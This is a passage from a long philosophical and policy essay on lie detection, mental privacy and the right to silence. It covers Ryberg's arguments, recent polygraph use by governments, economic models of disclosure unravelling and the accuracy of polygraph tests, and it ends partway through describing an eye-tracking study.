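The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has raised the hardest problem for a right to mental privacy. In *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy* (2016), he observes that people work out what others think all the time from a look or a tone of voice, often against the other person's wishes, and nobody supposes that this violates a right. If using a machine to do the same thing does violate one, some difference between the two methods must explain why. Ryberg considers four possible differences and rejects them all.

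Wolpe suggests that scanners are different because they reach the mind directly. Ryberg replies that scans are also indirect, since researchers need several technical and theoretical steps to infer a thought from a brain image. In any case, saying that machines take a different route doesn't explain why the difference matters.

In Ryberg's view, reliability also fails to distinguish wrongful mind reading from the ordinary kind. No method is infallible, so defenders of the right would have to pick some level of accuracy at which mind reading becomes wrong, and any level looks arbitrary. Ordinary mind reading can also be very reliable. If I have just watched someone eat a biscuit and she then denies it, I can be fairly sure she is lying.

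Ryberg takes the argument about control more seriously. A person can try to look innocent or smile through a bad mood, while a scanner seems to bypass this. But people can't stop themselves from blushing or trembling, and a bus passenger who doesn't know that someone is watching can't control what he gives away. A person can also ruin a brain scan by moving her tongue, and even with better equipment she could to some extent choose what to think about. Finally, machines might be worse because they gather more information, but Ryberg asks how anyone would measure this, and why two minutes of mind reading should be permissible and two and a half minutes a violation.

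Ryberg concludes only that no one has yet explained why strapping someone into a scanner would be wrong as a violation of mental privacy, and he invites readers with a better explanation to publish it. The scan could still be wrong because it violates her right over her body or does more harm than good.

The biscuit example is not enough to support Ryberg's argument. I know that the woman is lying because I saw her eat the biscuit, and I haven't got anything out of her that she was keeping to herself. A lie detector matters most when the questioner has no such evidence, as when the employer asks the applicant whether she is pregnant. People are poor at spotting lies from behaviour alone, so a good detector would be far more reliable than they are in these cases. Ryberg's argument is stronger for people who know each other well, since the man planning a surprise party may have as little chance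 of deceiving his wife as of deceiving a machine. The complaint about arbitrary lines isn't decisive either. Most people would agree that a neighbour may practise the trumpet for an hour but not all night, though nobody can name the minute at which it becomes wrong.

The most promising difference is that the applicant can resist ordinary questioning by changing the subject or practising keeping a straight face. If she blushes, the employer learns only that she is embarrassed, as many women would be at such a question whether or not they were pregnant. A reliable detector would leave no room for other explanations. Ryberg's point about moving one's tongue works only if the examiner would put up with it, which the secret police might not. Someone who has just heard the word "attic" also can't easily avoid thinking of it.

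McCarthy-Jones replies to Ryberg that lie detection creates an imbalance of power. In ordinary conversation, each person can read the other, but someone who owns the technology has a more than natural ability to see into people who have no comparable ability to see into him. This reply gives more reason to restrict the use of lie detection by employers and police forces than by friends, since the pianist and her friend could each buy a detector and neither would then have the advantage.

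Ryberg also tests the four differences one at a time, though they could matter in combination. A method might wrong people because it is reliable, hard to resist and available to only one side, even if each of these features is harmless alone. A company that used a device on millions of customers would add scale, which people watching faces cannot match. This seems the best reply to Ryberg, but it creates a problem for writers who want special rights for the brain, because a program that accurately judged sincerity from someone's emails could have all the same features.

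### When protecting one mind restricts another

In *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, the philosopher Parker Crutchfield makes a different argument against cognitive liberty, comparing it to property. When a neighbour cooks with the windows open, tiny particles of food drift into your house. If you had a right against every intrusion on your property, he could not cook, so a right meant to protect freedom would restrict his. Minds are even more exposed. Advertisements, loud noises, the wording of a question and the frame around a painting all affect what people think, often without their noticing. Crutchfield considers many ways to distinguish these everyday influences from drugs and brain stimulation, and argues that each one either forbids something innocent or permits something that defenders of cognitive liberty want to forbid.

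Crutchfield's criticism concerns protection from *influence*. He leaves any right against surveillance of the mind intact because he thinks surveillance, unlike influence, is not a normal part of human life, though he notes that Ryberg might disagree. Most lie detection is surveillance, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to it. It would apply to the "deception inhibitor" that Wolpe imagines, which uses magnetic pulses to disrupt whatever part of the brain people need for lying. Crutchfield would say that cognitive liberty gives no protection against this device, but that a right over one's own body might.

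Still, his worry carries over to lie detection if Ryberg is right that people constantly watch each other's minds. If the friend had a claim against *every* means of finding out that he was lying, the pianist would not be allowed to study his face or recall that he had also called her last six concerts lovely. She would hardly be free to wonder whether he meant it, though her wondering is as much a part of her mental life as his opinion is a part of his own. A claim against detection must therefore still allow listeners to observe and judge for themselves.

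### Which liars each argument protects

The argument from power justifies lies by what they achieve. It covers Schindler and the householder, whose lies kept people alive, but not the car seller. It gives little support to the friend at the concert, whose lie about piano playing doesn't protect anyone from a tyrant. It gives the job applicant some support if an employer's power over her is unjust enough, and the essayist worries about large companies predicting which of their staff want to leave.

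The argument from privacy doesn't depend on what a lie achieves, or even on whether anyone lies. An applicant who truthfully said that she wasn't pregnant would have the same complaint about being scanned by the employer as one who lied. Wolpe's absolute version also protects the seller's belief that his brakes are failing. Without consent, a buyer may not scan the seller, and the police may not scan a kidnapper who denies knowing where the child is. One commenter on the essay thought this the much stronger objection to mind reading, because it makes the intrusion wrong in itself and not only when the wrong people do it. It is certainly broader, since anyone who accepts it in this form has to protect malicious liars as fully as kind ones.

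A relative right like Farahany's could avoid that result by letting the buyer check the seller's word while barring the employer from using lie detection. But the two cases then differ in whether the questioner is entitled to the truth, which is also the test for the writers who think we may lie to people with no claim to it. Privacy explains why there is something to protect, but not who may override that protection.

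The arguments also differ on whether consent is enough. If the objection is to intrusion, a man may volunteer for a scan to prove his innocence, as long as nobody pressures him. The essayist fears what dictators would do with the technology, and so asks people not to sell their brain recordings, because every recording helps to build the technology.

These opponents of lie detection disagree most sharply about a government minister who denies taking bribes. Those who object because it strengthens the powerful have no reason to protect him and might want to see him tested on live television, but Wolpe would have to let him refuse.

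## The view that lie detection should be used where the truth matters most

Supporters of lie detection think that letting the minister refuse a test gets the priorities wrong. They point to the damage that malicious lies do, and argue that detectors could catch most of the worst ones without being used on the friend at the concert.

### Zones of candour

Sam Harris, who thinks white lies do more harm than people suppose, argues in an essay for the website Edge that lie detection should be used where the truth matters most. He counts among the harms of deception every misdeed that lies help to sustain, including infidelity, Ponzi schemes, premeditated murder, terrorism and genocide. He therefore thinks deception may damage cooperation more than violence does.

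The count is a bit too high. A Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, would collapse as soon as its manager had to say truthfully where the returns came from. But a regime that is committing genocide doesn't have to answer anyone's questions, and a lie detector would have helped the Nazis find people like Schindler.

Harris wants a machine that checks whether a person is reporting her thoughts honestly, which he expects to be much easier to build than one that reads thoughts. Once such machines are cheap and unobtrusive, he imagines them behind the wood panelling of every courtroom and boardroom, with everyone aware that they might be there. These rooms would be "zones of obligatory candor". Harris thinks people would miss the freedom to lie at a press conference or a job interview about as little as they now miss the freedom to undress in a restaurant. The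 machines wouldn't have to run constantly, since people would stop lying if they believed that someone could check.

Limiting lie detection to certain zones answers the worry about white lies. A detector can't separate malicious lies from kind ones, but it wouldn't have to if people switched it on only where malicious lies do the most damage. Kind lies would still be possible elsewhere, so the friend in the dressing room could still praise the concert.

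But where someone tells a lie is only a rough guide to how much it matters. Infidelity comes first on Harris's list of misdeeds, and unfaithful husbands do most of their lying at home. The job interview is one of his examples of a zone, and an applicant might falsely say there that she isn't pregnant. Lie detection confined to his zones would therefore catch her and miss most of the husband's lies. Limiting it to certain questions would work better. An employer could check what the applicant says about her qualifications but not what she says about pregnancy. Harris doesn't propose this, though nothing in his argument rules it out.

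He also does not think that people outside the zones have a right to lie. In *Lying*, he calls every lie "a direct assault upon the autonomy of those we lie to" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012). It is hard to see how he could object if the pianist bought a detector for her living room.

### What people would gain from being believed

Honest people would benefit too, because they could prove that they were sincere. A buyer who can't tell safe cars from dangerous ones will offer less for both, so honest sellers lose money because of dishonest ones. With a detector, an honest seller could get the full price. (He might still be wrong about his brakes.)

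The economist David Friedman applies this reasoning to whole firms, supposing that almost everyone could afford a reliable detector. A firm makes something itself when that costs less than buying it, and the risk that a supplier is lying makes buying more expensive. A detector would reduce that risk, and it would also reduce waste inside the firm, where workers and bosses each say what they want the other to believe. Friedman can't say whether firms would grow or shrink, but since both effects would lower costs, he expects society to become richer.

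He is less sure about governments. They might grow if tax evasion keeps them small, or shrink if they depend on lying to their citizens. For evidence, he suggests looking at societies such as the Comanche, who believed anyone who broke a certain kind of oath would die. If nearly everyone believed that, the oath would have worked somewhat like a lie detector.

A writer on an internet forum introduces a 2012 paper about brain scans as court evidence, and complains that it overlooks hiring, friendship and cooperation in general. The writer favours "decentralized" detection, in which ordinary people own the machines and small groups use them to build trust. The writer thinks that exploitative people infiltrate most communities and drive out the talented ones, and that groups could open up to newcomers if they could spot the exploitative ones. The writer also suggests that a large majority of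 the world's problems might disappear.

One commenter couldn't think of a friendship that a brain scan would improve, since anyone who needed a scan to trust a friend already had a deeper problem. Another replied that friendship comes in degrees, and that people sometimes have to decide whether to trust a friend of a friend. That seems right, but the first commenter also made a better objection, that people who go on to steal or become violent may honestly intend not to. A detector could establish that a new member means well today, but not how they will behave later, which is much of what friends need to know about each other.

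The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could get used to being easy to read. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Important Is Lying?* (2011), he argues that foragers spent their whole lives studying the same few dozen people and learned to read their faces and voices, so good lie detectors might only restore that level of transparency. This is a useful reply to McCarthy-Jones's evolutionary warning. It doesn't address his point about unequal power, because foragers could all read each other.

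### Torture and self-deception

Friedman is unusually frank about the dangers of lie detection. In his fantasy novel *Salamander*, some mages can tell when a person is lying, and a prince points out that this makes torture effective. A torturer normally can't tell a true confession from one invented to stop the pain, but with a lie detector he can, so he knows when to continue. Friedman adds that the public might object less to torture, because officials could say that an innocent suspect only has to declare his innocence and the machine will clear him.

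The danger is greatest for people like the householder. If he says under torture that the fugitive has left for the coast, the armed men will know that he is lying and keep torturing him. Zones don't protect him, because his torturers won't be following Harris's rules. Good portable detectors create this danger no matter where the law allows their use.

Friedman also concedes that a detector tests only what people believe, so it would favor politicians who are good at believing whatever suits them. One of his readers predicts that such people would end up running most institutions. This is a problem for Harris's press conferences, where a candidate who had talked himself into an impossible promise would pass and a more realistic one might not. It matters less for specific questions about the past, because a minister who may persuade himself that his tax plan will pay for itself will find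 it harder to forget taking a bribe.

### Testing the powerful

The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*, a column on new technology, considers limiting accurate lie detection to random tests of government officials, senior and junior, about illegal influences on their work. The columnist notes that some estimates put the money involved in corruption as high as a trillion dollars a year, but thinks more is lost because honest businesses avoid corrupt countries. The columnist adds that anyone who dislikes the idea of a machine examining his brain can choose another career.

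This proposal limits both who takes the test and what the examiner may ask. It would catch a minister who took bribes without testing the applicant, the friend or the householder. The examiner could not ask the minister about his love life, so he could still lie about it.

A short proposal on another internet forum focuses on another powerful group, researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). It would use brain scans to check whether they are spies and whether they would respect democratic values if the technology gave them great power. The author argues that even an imperfect test would help, because investigators could look more closely at anyone who seemed suspicious.

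If such systems could give a few people enormous power, the truth probably matters as much here as anywhere. But the question about spying is the only one about a fact that the researcher certainly knows. To answer the question about power, he has to predict his own behaviour in a situation nobody has ever been in, and he might sincerely say yes and be wrong. The proposal also needs an examiner everyone can trust, because one who wanted the technology for himself could use the scans to get rid of researchers who would resist him.

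### Who draws the boundary?

Madagascar has tried something close to the Humanist column's idea, though with a polygraph rather than an accurate detector. In March 2026, AP (2026) reported that Michael Randrianirina, a colonel who had seized power the previous October, would require candidates for minister to take a test to root out corruption. He wanted people who were "more than 60% clean". He also said the test would show "who is going to betray the youth struggle", according to Graphic Online's *Madagascar’s military ruler decrees that ministers must pass lie detector tests*, so it was a test of loyalty as well as corruption from the start. The new government kept 17 ministers in their old posts, according to Radar Africa's *Madagascar’s interim leader forms government excluding Gen Z members*, so the clean-up may not have been very thorough.

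American officials have similarly widened the use of lie detection. The FBI used to reserve polygraphs mostly for staff it suspected of betraying the country or committing serious offences. Marcus's *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* describes reports that examiners had also asked a senior employee whether he or she had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he doesn't order polygraph tests. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker compares this with his announcement in April 2025 that the bureau would use them to find leakers, and with a New York Times report that he had ordered recent tests.

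People who control a test can also excuse their allies from it. Defense One (2025) carried a report that Patel had granted waivers to two officials who did not pass their polygraph exams. It also alleged that he had waived the exam for his deputy, Dan Bongino. Bongino replied that he had met every background-check requirement for his job, but *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam* (Washington Examiner) notes that he did not explicitly mention the polygraph.

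The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft Pentagon plan that would have subjected more than 5,000 people to random tests, with no stated limit on who could be tested. In the summer of 2026, investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff after journalists reported that missile stocks were running low. The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) says that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was not among them. Nobody reportedly failed the questions about leaks, but the tests were also meant to scare others out of talking to reporters, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why has the Trump administration ordered staff to take polygraph tests?* (2026). McHardy's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026) recounts that in November, the attorney general's chief of staff gave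 a group of political appointees 48 hours to confess to leaking or face a possible polygraph.

The officials behind these tests would say that they too are using lie detection where the truth matters most. A Justice Department spokesperson argued that leaks can endanger national security and public safety, and some can. But the administration was publicly denying that it was short of weapons, so whoever leaked the figures may have been correcting a falsehood. If that person then denied being the source, that was the kind of self-protective lie many people would defend. Random tests of officials could expose corrupt ministers or silence whistleblowers, depending on who writes the questions. The columnist's plan needs a law that sets the questions and an examiner who is independent of the government.

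### Can people stay outside?

Legislation can also move the boundary of where lie detection is allowed. In England and Wales, Parliament first authorised compulsory polygraph tests for certain sex offenders on release from prison, and later extended them to people convicted of terrorism and domestic abuse. In *Falling behind the PACE*, Kotsoglou and Oswald (2025) used freedom of information requests to study police use beyond these laws. They found that some forces had policies for testing people who were only suspects, or for using the results in decisions about contact with children. They call the boundaries of police use "undefined and potentially elastic". Liberty Investigates' *Rise of polygraph testing sparks concern about police powers* found that thirteen forces carried out more than 700 tests in 2022, a five-year high. All this happened even though the criminal courts won't accept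 polygraph results, and an accurate machine would be much more tempting to use.

Zones could also spread without any official decision, because people who refuse a test look suspicious. *Social consequences of a real lie detector* (2010), a blog post about Harris's ideas, accepts that an accurate machine would reduce wrongful convictions and acquittals. But it predicts that people would soon want to test whether a bishop believes his church's doctrine, or whether a man who has just proposed really wants children, and that anyone who declined would seem insincere.

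A commenter on that post, apparently a lawyer in Vancouver, already uses the polygraph in this way. He has his client take the test and, if the client passes, invites the other side to take one too. Nobody has accepted, and he treats each refusal as further evidence that his client is honest. Another commenter pointed out that if the client fails, the lawyer can say nothing about it. An opponent who knows that polygraphs make mistakes also has an innocent reason to refuse. If the detector were accurate, the opponent would lose that reason, and refusing would look worse.

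This makes it harder to say that people enter zones by choice. Diners who want to smoke can eat at home, but most people can't do without a job. If only one employer scanned applicants, the pregnant woman could apply elsewhere, but if every employer did, she would have to accept the scan or stay unemployed. A critic of the trust-building post expects employers to rank workers by their love for the company and push out those at the bottom. That prediction may be too gloomy, but the critic is right that consent means little if refusing shuts a person out of ordinary life.

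The advice "Don't become a government official" is fairer to a would-be minister, who has other ways to earn a living and is asking for power over other people, than to an administrative assistant at the Pentagon who took the job before anyone proposed random tests. Michael Feinberg, a senior FBI agent who says the bureau threatened him with a polygraph over a friendship, avoided the test only by resigning.

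### The lies that supporters would leave alone

Most supporters of detection don't want to monitor the friend at the concert. Harris puts the machines in courtrooms and boardrooms, and the Humanist column would test only officials. Friedman imagines almost everyone having a detector, but he expects that people would never ask their friends and family certain questions. The trust-building post similarly suggests that groups could agree to stay silent on certain subjects. Hanson's argument is the main exception, since foragers could presumably tell when a friend was only being nice about their singing.

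People who hold this view concede a lot by accepting that even accurate lie detection should have limits, but they don't concede that the friend has a right to lie. They think he is safe from detection because his lie isn't worth catching, or because the pianist has the tact not to check.

The applicant needs more than tact from the employer, because the employer has money at stake. Supporters could protect her by banning questions about pregnancy from monitored interviews, which would only slightly weaken their case against fraud. Their position would then be close to that of Farahany, who also makes the limits depend on the purpose of the test.

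## Whether refusing to answer can replace lying

The critic who expected employers to rank workers by their love for the company also argued more generally that lie detectors should be banned because someone who can't lie, and can't stay silent without others assuming the worst, can't have any secrets. The critic expected couples to interrogate each other constantly and to split up as soon as one of them refused to answer.

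Much depends on whether refusing to answer protects privacy as well as lying does. If a pregnant job applicant could protect her privacy just as well by saying "I'd rather not discuss that", a lie detector would do her little harm, and strict opponents of lying could fairly tell her to keep quiet. If the employer would conclude from her refusal that she is pregnant, the detector takes away the only protection she had. Lawyers call it an adverse inference when someone concludes from a refusal to answer that the person has something to hide. Economists have studied when it makes sense to draw one.

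### How silence gives a secret away

Suppose an employer wants to know how loyal his ten workers are. Each has a different loyalty score from 1 to 10, which she knows and he doesn't. He has an accurate lie detector, but nobody has to take the test. If a worker reveals her score, he treats her accordingly. If she stays silent, he treats her as the average of all the silent workers.

If all ten stay silent, the employer treats each as a 5.5, so the 10 does better by speaking. The other nine average 5, so the 9 speaks too, and the average of those still silent falls to 4.5. This continues because the highest scorer in a silent group is always above the group's average. When only the 2 and the 1 are left, he treats both as 1.5, so the 2 speaks. The 1 can keep quiet, but the employer can now infer her score from her silence.

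Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in an article on warranties the same year, independently worked it out for sellers who know more than their customers about their goods. Nobody forces the workers to answer, but each one who does makes silence look worse for the rest.

The possibility of lying blocks unravelling. Without the detector, any worker, even a 1, can claim to be a 10. The employer therefore learns nothing from the claim and goes on treating everyone as a 5.5, so the real 10 has no reason to speak. This also protects low scorers who stay silent rather than lie, because the employer can't rely on their colleagues' claims. A detector would expose them along with the liars, and would turn many ordinary questions into what McCarty calls trap questions.

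Unravelling can also do good, since a car buyer could avoid any seller who refused a lie detector test about the car's brakes. But unravelling works equally well on facts that are none of the questioner's business.

### Giving up privacy for a discount

In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Peppet (2011) applies this reasoning to personal information. He argues that giving people more control over their data, as privacy lawyers have mostly tried to do, won't save their privacy, because people with favourable facts will use that control to disclose them. He describes a driver who lets his insurer monitor his car in return for a discount of up to 25% for driving carefully. Once enough careful drivers accept monitors, the insurer may assume that anyone who refuses one drives badly. An executive whose company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León made the same point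 about people who declined to register: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

The monitors and databases that worried Peppet can verify how fast someone drove or whether a landlord evicted her. An accurate lie detector could also verify whether she likes her boss or intends to stay in her job, so it would extend unravelling to opinions and plans, which people can now misreport without much risk.

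One of Peppet's students learned that another woman was telling every prospective employer that she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt that this forced her to say something similar, since employers might hold her silence against her. She could have said it even if it wasn't true, but with a lie detector she would have had to either reveal her plans or stay silent and accept the suspicion.

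Peppet admits that it is hard to say exactly what harm this kind of pressure does. A bad driver has no obvious right to make careful drivers subsidise his insurance. That argument is fair for driving but much weaker for a woman's plans to have children, which many people think an employer should ignore even if they affect profits.

### When suspects keep quiet

Silence may replace lying better where the law tells listeners to ignore it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that a right to silence helps only guilty suspects, because innocent ones want to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, agree that innocent suspects usually talk, but argue that they benefit when guilty ones stay silent. The right they discuss is a rule that jurors may not treat silence as evidence of guilt.

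Their model includes a witness who is truthful but confused. Suppose she knows she has seen the suspect before, but can't say whether it was at a robbery or at a bus station. An innocent man she saw at the station can safely say he was there. The robber would like to tell the same story, but he doesn't know which innocent place she has in mind. If he guesses wrong and says they met at a football match, his lie will help convict him.

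If silence would also count against the robber, he may as well guess, and some robbers will guess right. Jurors who know this will trust the bus station story less, even from an innocent man, and may convict him. If silence is safe, the robber has an attractive alternative to lying, and the innocent man's story stays credible.

The argument works only when the other evidence is moderately strong. If it is weak, jurors will acquit an innocent suspect anyway, and if it is strong, a guilty suspect does better to confess. A suspect with a conclusive alibi doesn't need other people to keep quiet. Seidmann and Stein would keep lies to the police punishable, because the argument requires guilty suspects to prefer silence to lying.

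Bibas (2003), in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*, replies that real suspects don't behave like this. About 80 to 90% of them talk to the police. Roughly 46% deny their guilt, almost four times as many as stay silent. Unless the police are questioning huge numbers of innocent people, many guilty suspects must be lying even though they have the right to silence. Bibas thinks they have good reasons to lie. A successful lie can send the police after someone else, and only about 6% of American felony defendants go to trial, so most suspects have little use for a strategy designed to impress jurors.

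These figures show that the right separates guilty suspects from innocent ones much less neatly than the model predicts. The right may still have an effect, depending on how many more suspects would lie without it. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, reports that the best data are inconsistent with rival models of interrogation but not with his own.

An accurate lie detector would weaken this defence of silence. Any innocent suspect could take the test and get something like an ironclad alibi, so innocent people would no longer need guilty ones to keep quiet. Refusing would also reveal more. Seidmann and Stein concede that their argument fails if the prosecution can show that the police questioned every possible suspect and all but one answered, because that suspect's silence is then equivalent to a confession. This kind of unravelling would happen more often if suspects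 could clear themselves with a machine.

### What stops unravelling

The ten workers all reveal their scores only because the example leaves out several things that protect silence in practice, such as principle. Suppose the worker who scores 10 thinks loyalty tests are degrading and refuses to take one. The 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 still gain by revealing their scores, but then the process stops. The workers who remain silent are the 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their average is 4, so the 4 has nothing to gain by speaking. The 10's refusal has hidden the scores of four other people, but she loses a lot by it because the employer now treats her as a 4.

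Some people do withhold information even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an American admissions test. The highest scorers disclosed their results, but not everyone in the middle did, and women and African Americans were more likely to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that members of these groups had come to see the test as unfair and resisted it on principle. Peppet doubts that such norms will often survive when disclosure is worth a lot of money. Friends might therefore manage to keep some subjects off limits, which was the hope expressed in the trust-building post, but people competing for the same job probably wouldn't.

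Unravelling may also stop early if people dislike answering. Suppose the workers would give up two points to avoid the test. The 6 still takes it, because she ends up with the equivalent of 4, while the average for workers 1 to 6 is only 3.5. The 5 would end up with 3, which is also what she gets by refusing along with the four workers below her. If she refuses, five of the six scores remain secret. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a disclosure cost rules out complete unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. If these workers would give up only a tenth of a point to avoid the test, everyone but the 1 would take it.

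Silence also reveals less when the speaker may not know the answer. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that listeners then can't tell whether someone is hiding something or doesn't know. If a seller won't say how many oranges are in a sealed crate, there may be very few, or he may never have counted them. Peppet explains that a seller who hasn't counted can't prove it. A lie detector would let him do so, because it tests what a person believes. Buyers would then have more reason to suspect sellers who said nothing.

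Listeners also tend to be less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold information. These players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many of their partners weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Silence should therefore work better with a neighbour who asks once than with a personnel manager who has interviewed hundreds of people and seen how they turned out.

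Even a suspicious listener may learn from a refusal only that the answer is bad, not what it is. Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings printed the fat content and makers of fattier ones didn't, so shoppers couldn't easily tell a fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Refusing to answer therefore gives some protection to secrets with many possible answers. When Firmus refused to tell the emperor's officers where the fugitive was, they learned that he knew the place, but not where it was.

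### Bans on asking, telling and using

Legislators can also try to protect silence, most obviously by forbidding the question, but Peppet thinks such bans rarely work. He quotes the economist Robert Frank, who pointed out that even if employers may not ask women whether they plan to have children, a woman who doesn't plan to can still say so. Employers will then draw conclusions about the women who stay silent.

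Banning people from disclosing the information would prevent this. American law forbids banks from discussing their official examinations in public, because if healthy banks published their results, customers would leave the others. But it would be bizarre to forbid a woman from saying she isn't pregnant, and Peppet thinks American courts would strike down a law against disclosing such things on a résumé.

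Peppet concludes that a ban on *using* the information is the most promising of the three. For example, a 2008 US law bars insurers from using genetic information, so people with good test results should gain nothing by showing them. Such bans are hard to pass, partly because they stop people from making deals that both sides want. They are also hard to enforce when another fact can stand in for the forbidden one. Some American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid, but they can favour those who apply early, who are less likely to need it.

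### Refusing every time

People can also make a refusal uninformative by refusing to answer no matter what the truth is. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for AI systems, which it argues society should hold to stricter standards of truthfulness than people. It calls the practice "glomarisation", after the CIA's refusal in the 1970s to confirm or deny that it had records about a ship called the Glomar Explorer. For instance, an AI personal assistant might decline to give anyone information about its owner without her permission. If a caller asks whether she is in hospital, the assistant has to decline even when she is at home, because otherwise its refusal would reveal that she is ill.

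Evans and colleagues would support this with norms against asking an employee's assistant about the employee's private life, and perhaps laws against some questions. They would also consider a few closely supervised exceptions, such as letting the police use untruthful AI systems undercover if a court approves.

Refusing consistently is harder for people than for AI assistants. A developer can build an assistant that declines every time, but an applicant who isn't pregnant gives up an advantage whenever she declines to say so. McCarty's idea that everyone would learn to evade trap questions seems too optimistic once people can prove their answers, because those with nothing to hide would benefit from answering.

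They might still keep quiet so that their later silences reveal less. Grubb (2011) shows in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* that someone who conceals good news along with bad can make listeners less suspicious of silence on other occasions. This takes repeated dealings with the same listener, so it would help the friend at the concert more than the applicant. If he never commented on the pianist's playing, she would learn nothing from his silence after a bad night. But he would also have to say nothing after the best performance of her life, which many people would find colder than a white lie.

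Evans and colleagues propose a stricter standard of truthfulness for AI systems than for people. They say protecting a right to lie may matter more for humans, because without the ability to lie people might lose some freedom of speech and find it harder to protect their privacy. They add that AI systems might eventually have interests that deserve similar protection. They discuss this only briefly, but unravelling is a good reason to accept their point about human privacy, since people who gain from disclosing can't easily agree to keep quiet.

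### The applicant and the householder

A ban on asking job applicants about pregnancy can protect them if it also restricts lie detection. Without a detector, any woman can say that she isn't pregnant, so saying it proves little and staying silent reveals little. If employers had detectors and the law only forbade them to ask, women who weren't pregnant could volunteer to prove it, and a pregnant applicant's silence would give her away. The law would therefore also have to forbid employers to test what applicants say about pregnancy, even at an applicant's request, or to use the results. Some employers would break the law, but they would risk losing their businesses, and rejected applicants could sue them.

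A ban on testing protects the applicant's silence by leaving other women able to lie. That is awkward for anyone who thinks she should keep quiet because lying is wrong. She may never lie, but she benefits because employers can't check what other candidates say. A ban on using the information doesn't depend on other women's lies, though it depends on employers obeying it when they know the answer.

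No ban can protect the householder, because the armed men won't obey it. Suppose they question ten households in his street, and he is the only one hiding anybody. Without a detector, all ten say that nobody is there, and the men learn nothing from the answers. With a detector, the other nine tell the truth and pass, so when he refuses to answer, the men search his attic. His refusal can't leave several bad answers open, as Firmus's did, because the men's question has only two answers.

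His neighbours could help him by also refusing to answer, but each would risk death to protect a stranger, when a true answer would send the men away. Even if all ten households refused, the men could search every house, and they wouldn't need to search if they had a machine that registered a silent man's reactions.

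## How accurate lie detectors are, and whether they can tell harmful lies from harmless ones

A machine that registered the householder's reactions could get the fugitive killed even if it weren't very accurate. If it picked the right room slightly more often than guessing would, the armed men would use it, because searching the wrong room takes only a few minutes. A court or an employer should want much greater accuracy, since some mistakes will hurt people who told the truth.

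A test's *sensitivity* is the share of liars it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of truthful people it flags. A machine that flagged everyone would catch every liar but be useless, because it would also flag every truthful person. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide this problem. If half the speakers were lying, that machine would be 50% accurate, only slightly below the average of about 54% for unaided people.

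### The polygraph and the petty lies it relies on

Polygraph examiners mostly use the comparison question test, which mixes relevant questions about the crime with comparison questions about common misdeeds. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives "Did you rob the Mart last night?" as an example of a relevant question and "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?" as an example of a comparison question. Nearly everyone has taken something, and the examiner expects most people to deny it or at least worry about their answer. A robber should react more strongly to the relevant question, and an innocent suspect to the comparison question.

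The polygraph test depends on innocent people telling small self-protective lies. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes its control questions as ones that most people tend to answer with a lie, such as whether they have ever stolen from their workplace. An innocent suspect passes because his petty lie bothers him more than the accusation does. The polygraph therefore compares how much two questions disturb him, which is a poor guide to whether he is lying if he has another reason to be upset. An innocent man whose wife has been murdered may react strongly when an examiner asks whether he killed her. *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* adds that some people hardly react, even under stress.

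Researchers disagree about how often the comparison question polygraph test goes wrong. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, combined 138 sets of results. They estimated that the test identifies 87.9% of liars and wrongly classes 15.7% of truthful people as lying, but warned that both figures are suspect because the studies scored the test in different ways. (Handler works for Converus, a lie-detection company.) Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, accept that the test beats chance but say that nobody knows its error rate.

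Researchers who study real cases have difficulty finding out who was guilty. They often rely on confessions, and the police press hardest for a confession from a suspect who has failed the test. A guilty suspect who passes is less likely to confess, so his case may never enter the study as a mistake. In experiments, researchers know who is guilty. Honts and colleagues found that the test did well in experiments too, though not as well as in real cases. They also found that accuracy rose with the examinee's motivation, which could explain the gap. But leaving some of the test's mistakes out of the studies of real cases would also produce this gap.

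### Testing what someone recognises

The concealed information test is designed to detect recognition, whether or not the person lies. Suppose a thief has stolen a gold ring. The examiner shows a suspect some earrings, a necklace, the ring, a brooch and a bracelet. The thief should react more strongly to the ring than to the other items, but an innocent suspect who doesn't know what was stolen should not.

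*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 people, 20 of whom had just carried out a mock theft. These 20 put on a black cap and gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, and copied exam questions from the lecturer's laptop. In the polygraph version, all 39 looked at four sets of pictures and named each item aloud, which didn't require the mock thieves to lie.

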